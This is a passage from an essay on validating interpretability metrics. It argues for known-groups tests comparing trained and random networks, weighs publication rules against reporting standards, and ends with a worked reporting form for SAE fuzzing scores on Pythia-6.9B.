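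The social science protocol does not justify making known-groups tests optional in interpretability. Its groups are documents that experts agree are high or low in the measured property, and such documents usually differ in many other ways. With networks, researchers can often choose what differs and match the rest. A known-groups test on well-matched networks also provides discriminant evidence, because it rules out the matched properties as explanations for a difference in scores.

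A measure can separate groups even when it is unclear what it measures. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied language models playing a text maze in which a wind carries the player onto a tile worth plus or minus 15 points. They looked for a direction in the activations that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. In Qwen3-4B, the direction distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.83 in games that announced the outcome in advance. It scored only 0.58 in games without the announcement, although the model had already seen its points in both kinds of game.

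Causal tests were inconclusive. Pushing the activations along the direction changed 3.8% of the model's moves, compared with at most 1% for other directions of the same size. But removing the direction hardly reduced the difference between the model's responses to good and bad announcements (from 0.313 to 0.303). The direction is related to outcomes and can influence behavior, but it isn't simply a measure of how good an outcome was. A known-groups test that used only announced games would not have shown this.

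Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should set out a network of predicted relations before designing a test of an ability such as reasoning. On this view, a known-groups result confirms one of many predictions. The approach is practical for language models because giving a model many extra tests is easier than testing the same people repeatedly.

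Freiesleben is more doubtful about the psychologist Borsboom's account, which holds that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in scores. It is unclear whether a language model has an attribute like reasoning. But researchers know that a planted circuit exists, and they can compare scores with and without it. Planted circuits therefore allow a more direct test of validity than psychologists usually have, provided the planting has no side effects that also change the score.

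A metric that passes a known-groups test still has other requirements to meet. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judges four families of methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and none meets all three. SAEs, for example, fail on reproducibility. A known-groups test helps most with falsifiability, because it specifies a result that would count against the metric.

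Lan and colleagues also describe an imaginary audit of a medical model that sorts cases by urgency. The audited study has sound baselines but measures only the probability of the answer "urgent". When the auditors compare that answer with a non-urgent one, several supposedly important components have almost no effect.

The test is most useful early in validation. If a metric fails to distinguish trained networks from random ones, researchers may be able to skip harder studies, or at least identify which claims to drop. Once a metric passes, they should spend most of their effort on comparing systems that are more alike.

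### Forms a requirement could take

A conference could make the test a condition of publication. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, already has a similar rule for data. Every dataset submitted to its Evaluations and Datasets track must include a standard file with information such as how it was created and its limitations. Under the call for papers, organizers can also reject a paper without review if its data or required code is inaccessible.

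Rules like these work well when compliance is easy to check, but deciding whether a null model suits a claim takes judgment. A researcher could satisfy a vague rule by comparing fuzzing scores on a trained model with scores on noise inputs and reporting a large gap. The report could leave out the comparison with a model that has random weights, which can score almost as high as the trained one.

The NeurIPS track doesn't require a known-groups test. In its 2026 call, the track asks authors to state which claims their work supports, under what assumptions and with what limitations. Under the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines, reviewers should assess the validity of proposed metrics, but the mandatory checks for papers on metrics cover only anonymity and code.

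A benchmark could instead admit only methods that succeed on systems with known answers. Everyone would face the same test, and the organizers could keep some systems private. But the rule could exclude a good method. Under this rule, MIB would have excluded the method that did best on GPT-2, because that method did worse than random on the planted network.

A reporting standard is less demanding. STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, covers what researchers should report about the patients, the test and the results, but sets no minimum accuracy. Lan and colleagues point to MIAME, which lists the minimum information to report about experiments that measure the activity of many genes at once. They also describe a case where better reporting might have helped. Two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network, and a third found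 that both were partly right but that their methods made them impossible to compare.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose a reporting standard for causal claims about the internals of networks, and want conferences to add it to their checklists. Authors would state whether a claim is causal, how their evidence is supposed to establish it, and what assumptions this requires. They would also test at least one assumption and explain how their conclusions would change if it were false. Papers that make no causal claim would be exempt. A known-groups requirement could similarly apply only to claims about learning or about a particular mechanism.

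Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found that none had a section on these assumptions. Five treated a metric such as faithfulness as sufficient support for a causal claim. They also report finding no such section in a sample of 30, but the people who coded those papers read only the abstracts and basic details, so they couldn't have seen one. The evidence for a gap therefore comes mainly from the ten papers, which Lin and Liu selected deliberately.

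Authors might respond to any standard with stock phrases. Lin and Liu want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions from perfunctory ones, and NeurIPS already tells reviewers to report placeholder text in dataset files. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigor. They also respond to the concern that the field is too young for standards, saying that early drafts would show where researchers disagree and that guidelines should stay open to revision.

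For now, a reporting standard is the best of these options. It doesn't need an agreed pass mark, which nobody could justify without knowing how large the gap between the groups should be. It also allows for the possibility that a failed test reflects a poor choice of groups instead of a poor metric. And if failure doesn't block publication, researchers have less reason to hide it or to adjust a metric until it passes.

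Failing the test should still have consequences. Mukundan and colleagues propose a "Validity Case" for AI systems that make judgments about people, which specifies what happens when the evidence falls short. The institution might have to narrow the permitted use, collect more evidence or withdraw the claim. For an interpretability metric, the usual consequence should be a narrower claim.

### A worked reporting form

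This form has seven lines, and researchers should complete the first four before they compute any scores. The entries use the fuzzing scores that Heap and colleagues reported for Pythia-6.9B, as if someone had offered them as evidence of learned computation, though Heap and colleagues did not make that claim.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Claim | The SAE latents reflect computation that Pythia-6.9B learned in training. |
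| 2. Metric | Fuzzing AUROC for 100 randomly chosen latents per SAE. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 writes the explanations and judges the passages. There is one SAE at every fourth layer, trained on 100 million tokens from the RedPajama text collection. |
| 3. Groups | The trained model, the same model at initialization, and two copies with redrawn weights, one of which keeps the trained embeddings. The trained model with noise inputs provides a floor. |
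| 4. Prediction | The trained model scores higher than the random ones, and noise inputs score about 0.5. No minimum gap. |
| 5. Result | Scores for the trained and random models overlap. Noise inputs score near 0.5. There is one network of each kind and no equivalence test. |
| 6. Rival explanations | Redrawing the weights keeps their typical size, so weight size is unlikely to be hiding a gap. Latents in the random models mostly respond to one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to explain. Nobody has checked whether another judging model would find a gap. |
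| 7. What the score supports | The explanations help predict where the latents are active. The score doesn't support the claim in line 1, although the claim may still be true. |

If the claim were only that the explanations describe when latents are active, the groups in line 3 would be the wrong ones to compare. A suitable comparison would use correct and shuffled explanations of the same latents, along with descriptions that are slightly too broad or too narrow.
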